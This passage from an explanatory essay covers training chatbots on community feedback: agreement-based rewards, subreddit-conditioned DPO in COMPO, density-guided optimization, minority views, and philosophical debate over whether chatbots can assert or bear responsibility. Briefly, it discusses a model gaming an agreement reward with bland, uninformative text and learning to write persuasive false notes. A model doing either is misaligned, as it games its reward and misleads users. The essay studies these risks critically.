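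Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose a way around the shortage. A developer would train a reward model to predict how different types of user would rate a note, then calculate the expected agreement score from those predictions and use it as the reward in fine-tuning. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback, but do not test it in their paper.

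Li and colleagues also warn that a model trained only for agreement would soon settle on safe, bland text. In the Mill Street example, "Opinions on the plan differ" might seem helpful to 75% of each group. It would then score 0.25, higher than every other answer here, despite containing no information about parking. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research.

Their other main worry is that a model could learn to write persuasive but false notes. Agreement between opponents is some evidence that an answer is fair, but both sides can be wrong about a fact. If drivers and cyclists all wrongly believe that the library opens on a bank holiday, an answer that repeats the mistake will get an excellent score.

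### Separate answers for separate communities

A company can also give each community its own answer. With a feedback memory, this only requires labelling each record with its community and searching only the records from the user's community. Fine-tuning a separate model for each community is harder because it splits scarce data among the models. A thousand ratings spread evenly over 187 communities would leave about five for each.

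Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, saved resources by training only five models for 187 subreddits, the forums that make up the website Reddit. They sorted the subreddits into five subjects, fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights for each subject, and put the subreddit's name before every question. Each model could therefore learn what the communities in its subject had in common and how they differed.

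The training data came from users' votes. Each example contained a question and two comments, and the preferred comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other even though it was posted later. Timing matters because early comments collect extra votes by being visible for longer. The researchers gathered more than a million such pairs, then applied supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

GPT-4 evaluated the models by judging which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. The first column compares each subject's model with one that had ordinary DPO training without subreddit names. The second shows how often the answers a model gave when it received a random subreddit's name beat those it gave with the right name.

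| Subject of the subreddits | Right name, against ordinary DPO | Random name, against right name |
|---|---|---|
| History | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Finance | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 46.1% |

The models had evidently learned something specific to each community, but the gains were modest. Human raters preferred their answers to those of ordinary DPO by 46.5% to 37.1%, with the rest ties. The advantage was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while results for history were mixed. The raters were guessing what a community would like, and only 58% of them used the subreddit at least occasionally. Newcomers first browsed it for five to ten minutes. Agreement between raters was limited, with a kappa of 0.36.

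A separate test suggests why the gains were small. When Kumar and colleagues trained reward models to predict which comment had more votes, adding the subreddit's name improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. The question often reveals the community anyway. The name helped most when the subreddit was hard for a classifier to predict from the question.

Newer models may need less training to make use of a community's name. *Handle with CARE* (2026) tested how well models could simulate the reactions of 207 subreddits. Telling the model which community to simulate brought the overall pattern of attitudes much closer to the real one, especially for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Reddit is huge and public, so the models' training data probably includes a lot of it. That data is unlikely to cover what the regulars at one town library think.

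### Learning from what a community accepts

Many communities have no votes that a developer could turn into pairs. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, try to infer a community's norms from the replies that it accepts, meaning those that stay up and attract engagement. Their method assumes that acceptable replies to similar messages resemble one another:

1. An embedding model turns the community's past messages and replies into vectors.
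2. For a new message, the system finds the most similar past messages (150 in the main tests) and collects the replies to them.
3. It scores each candidate reply by how closely those past replies surround it.
4. The higher-scoring candidate becomes the preferred answer in a pair, the lower-scoring one becomes the rejected answer, and the developer trains the chatbot on such pairs with DPO.

The score is an estimate of density:

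$$\text{density}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} K_\sigma(x, x_j), \qquad K_\sigma(x,x_j) = e^{-\|x-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ is the candidate's vector, $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the vectors of the past replies, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a past reply's influence fades with distance. With $\sigma = 1$ and three past replies, a candidate at distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 from them scores (0.88 + 0.88 + 0.61)/3, or 0.79. A candidate at distances of 2, 2 and 1.5 scores 0.20, so the method ranks the first candidate higher.

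Gerard and Volkova first checked the score against real votes in seven subreddits. It identified the comment with more votes in 57% to 72% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 65% to 80% for a reward model trained on people's votes. The score was nearly as accurate as the reward model in r/AskHistorians (72% against 74%) but much less accurate in r/AskCulinary (57% against 72%). Comparing candidates with a random sample of the whole community's replies, instead of replies to similar messages, worked less well in every subreddit.

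They then trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, for communities without labelled preferences. These were eating disorder support groups on three platforms and Russian-language groups that document an armed conflict. Three language models judged which answers were more relevant and sounded more like the community. According to the paper's results table, the new method beat supervised fine-tuning on the same community's text in 53.8% to 57.6% of comparisons, although the body of the paper gives a higher figure for one group. Domain experts' preferences on 200 examples correlated strongly with the models'.

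Sounding like a member is a doubtful goal in an eating disorder group, where some members may encourage one another to eat less. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that their method also reproduces a community's harmful norms and misinformation. They advise against using it across a whole platform, and regard it as a tool for analysis unless the community has consented and has ways to object.

### Do members endorse what they accept?

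A reply can stay up because members agree with it, because moderators saw no reason to remove it, or because nobody noticed it. Gerard and Volkova say explicitly that acceptance is neither endorsement nor consent. Acceptance reflects the habits of active members, the moderators' power and the platform's design. The data don't include people who read without posting or people who left because they disliked the norms.

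Some of their signals are especially ambiguous. They used replies and retweets on Twitter, and replies and whether a thread continued on the forums. But people also reply to argue, and bad advice can start a long thread.

In the test on Reddit votes, the density score did better than chance at predicting which comment in a pair voters preferred, but it was wrong in 28% to 43% of pairs. Both comments had stayed up long enough to collect votes, so survival could not explain why one did better. The score therefore captures some of what voters like. The pool of past replies included both popular and unpopular comments, so the score measured how typical a reply was. Typical replies in these subreddits tended to be somewhat more popular.

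Votes are better evidence of approval, but they reflect only the views of people who vote, and only on comments that moderators have left in place. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Gerard and Volkova asked a representative sample of members which answers they endorsed. A short survey of a community as small as the library's regular visitors would be cheap and would include people who never correct a chatbot.

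### Minority views and changing norms

Giving each community its own answers protects a group that has its own forum, but may do nothing for a minority within that forum. Kumar and colleagues had to treat each subreddit as if its members agreed, because Reddit publishes only vote totals. They also discarded pairs of comments in which the winner had less than twice as many votes as the other. This removes noise, but also the close votes in which a community is most divided. Kumar and colleagues warn that models tailored to a community could reinforce echo chambers and alienate members who differ from the majority.

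Density has a similar weakness. If a minority with its own way of discussing a subject writes 2% of a community's replies, only about three of the 150 past replies would typically be theirs. A candidate that suited them would get a low score even if the majority had no objection to it. Gerard and Volkova found that the score was generally less accurate where voters were more divided.

The agreement rule can also miss a minority. Suppose the library's step-free entrance is shut for repairs, but the chatbot says the building is accessible. Most visitors rate the answer as helpful because they have no reason to doubt it, while a few wheelchair users correct it. If ratings are averaged, the majority outweighs them. The agreement rule helps them only if they have disagreed with other raters often enough to form a recognisable group. A member of staff could settle the question by checking the entrance.

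Norms also change. Suppose a forum has 10,000 accepted replies on a subject when its members change their minds, and 500 new ones arrive each month. The old replies will outnumber the new ones for 20 months, and a model trained on all of them will keep favouring the old norm. If the chatbot posts in the forum too, its own outdated replies will add to the number that follow the old norm.

A developer could train only on recent replies, perhaps without losing much accuracy. In the Reddit test, the density score reached 95% of its best accuracy with between 50 and 1,450 pairs, depending on the subreddit. But a short period includes few replies from people who seldom post. In a month with 500 replies, a minority that writes 2% of them contributes ten. Neither study followed a community through a change in its norms. Gerard and Volkova recommend human supervision for groups that are small, polarised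 or changing quickly.

### Can users sanction a chatbot?

A person who keeps giving neighbours the wrong opening hours loses their trust, and so has a reason to be more careful. Some philosophers argue that only a speaker who is open to this kind of pressure can make an assertion, which means stating something as true.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for making assertions. An entity must produce outputs with a descriptive function, which roughly means that the outputs are supposed to represent things correctly. It must also be capable of being sanctioned by those it interacts with, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. They argue that a language model without fine-tuning fails the first requirement, and that a model fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first but fails the second.

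A thumbs-down is a sanction in the ordinary sense, but Butlin and Viebahn, quoted in Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025), require more. People must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn say that LaMDA and Sparrow, early chatbots from Google and DeepMind, fail the last condition because they have no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for them.

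*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) quotes an example of a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds, but it seems wrong to say that they have sanctioned it or that its readings are assertions.

Thumbs ratings resemble this button, but the link between the user and the change is weaker. Pressing the button enough times always recalibrates the same thermometer, whereas a chatbot's users can only submit ratings, and the company decides which ones to train on. The change appears only in a new version, which replaces the weights that produced the wrong answer. The chatbot is therefore sensitive to its users' judgements if "the chatbot" means the product, which changes over several months with the company's help, but not if it means one set of weights.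 Butlin and Viebahn allow that training on human assessments might make some models sensitive to their credibility, but ratings often measure whether an answer was pleasant rather than credible.

A shared memory comes closer to meeting the second condition, because a correction can change the next answer without a new version of the model. If the memory recorded that visitors had disputed the Friday opening hours the chatbot gives three times, the model could refer people to the official timetable. It would then be sensitive to its own reputation, at least in behaviour. But the operator still controls the memory and can delete the record.

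Neither mechanism meets the third condition. Faster updates or better ratings can change what a chatbot says, but they don't by themselves make losing credibility bad for it. According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests would probably require consciousness, or caring about some feature of oneself or one's surroundings. Someone who thinks a newer AI agent cares about its goals could argue that it qualifies, but they would need evidence about the agent itself, because a feedback button doesn't show that it cares.

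Williams and Bayne accept that chatbots may not be fully open to sanction, but doubt that assertion is all or nothing. They compare chatbots with toddlers, who learn from being told "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros" even though losing credibility isn't bad for them in any robust sense. They call both "proto-asserters", meaning that they have only some features of a full asserter, or have them only partly. They don't think thermometers make this category trivial, because a thermometer can't explain or defend its readings or switch between stating facts and telling stories. The dispute is therefore partly about whether an asserter must have something to lose, or whether that is just one feature of assertion among several.

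### Who answers for a false statement

Löhr writes about what speakers owe their listeners. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sunday owes that friend the truth, and an apology or excuse if the statement turns out to be false. When a chatbot makes the statement, the listener may find nobody who owes them this. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

Löhr accepts that in simple cases a chatbot speaks on behalf of its company. If a voice assistant orders chocolate from Amazon and socks arrive, Amazon owes the customer an apology. He also holds the company responsible for a defective product or racist remarks. But he imagines a more advanced assistant, Alexa 2.0, sold with a warning that it will make mistakes while it learns about its owner. If Alexa 2.0 wrongly says that the sun is shining, he thinks it would be inappropriate to blame Amazon, which could neither predict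 nor control that statement.

He concludes that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. This means that either chatbots don't really speak, and we have no adequate words for what they do, or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility to include them. He finds the second option more attractive. Butlin and Viebahn's argument points towards the first, at least for assertions a chatbot would make on its own behalf.

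Löhr's case against blaming the company depends on how the chatbot learns. He says current apps adapt to users by adjusting the apps' neural networks, which makes their mistakes hard to explain or prevent. But the best-known consumer chatbots adapt to individual users mainly through stored text that people can often inspect. When a company fine-tunes a shared model, it chooses the feedback, tests the new version and decides whether to release it. The company can't foresee everything the chatbot will say, but it has far more control than the seller of Alexa 2.0.

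Suppose a visitor misreads a sign and tells the library's chatbot that the library closes at 7 on Fridays. The chatbot stores this and repeats it to someone else, who arrives at 6:30 and finds the doors locked. The first visitor never spoke to the second. On Löhr's view, the chatbot's statement may still leave a gap, because no person made that claim to the second visitor. But the library chose to share corrections before anyone had checked them, and the second visitor can reasonably expect an apology from its staff.
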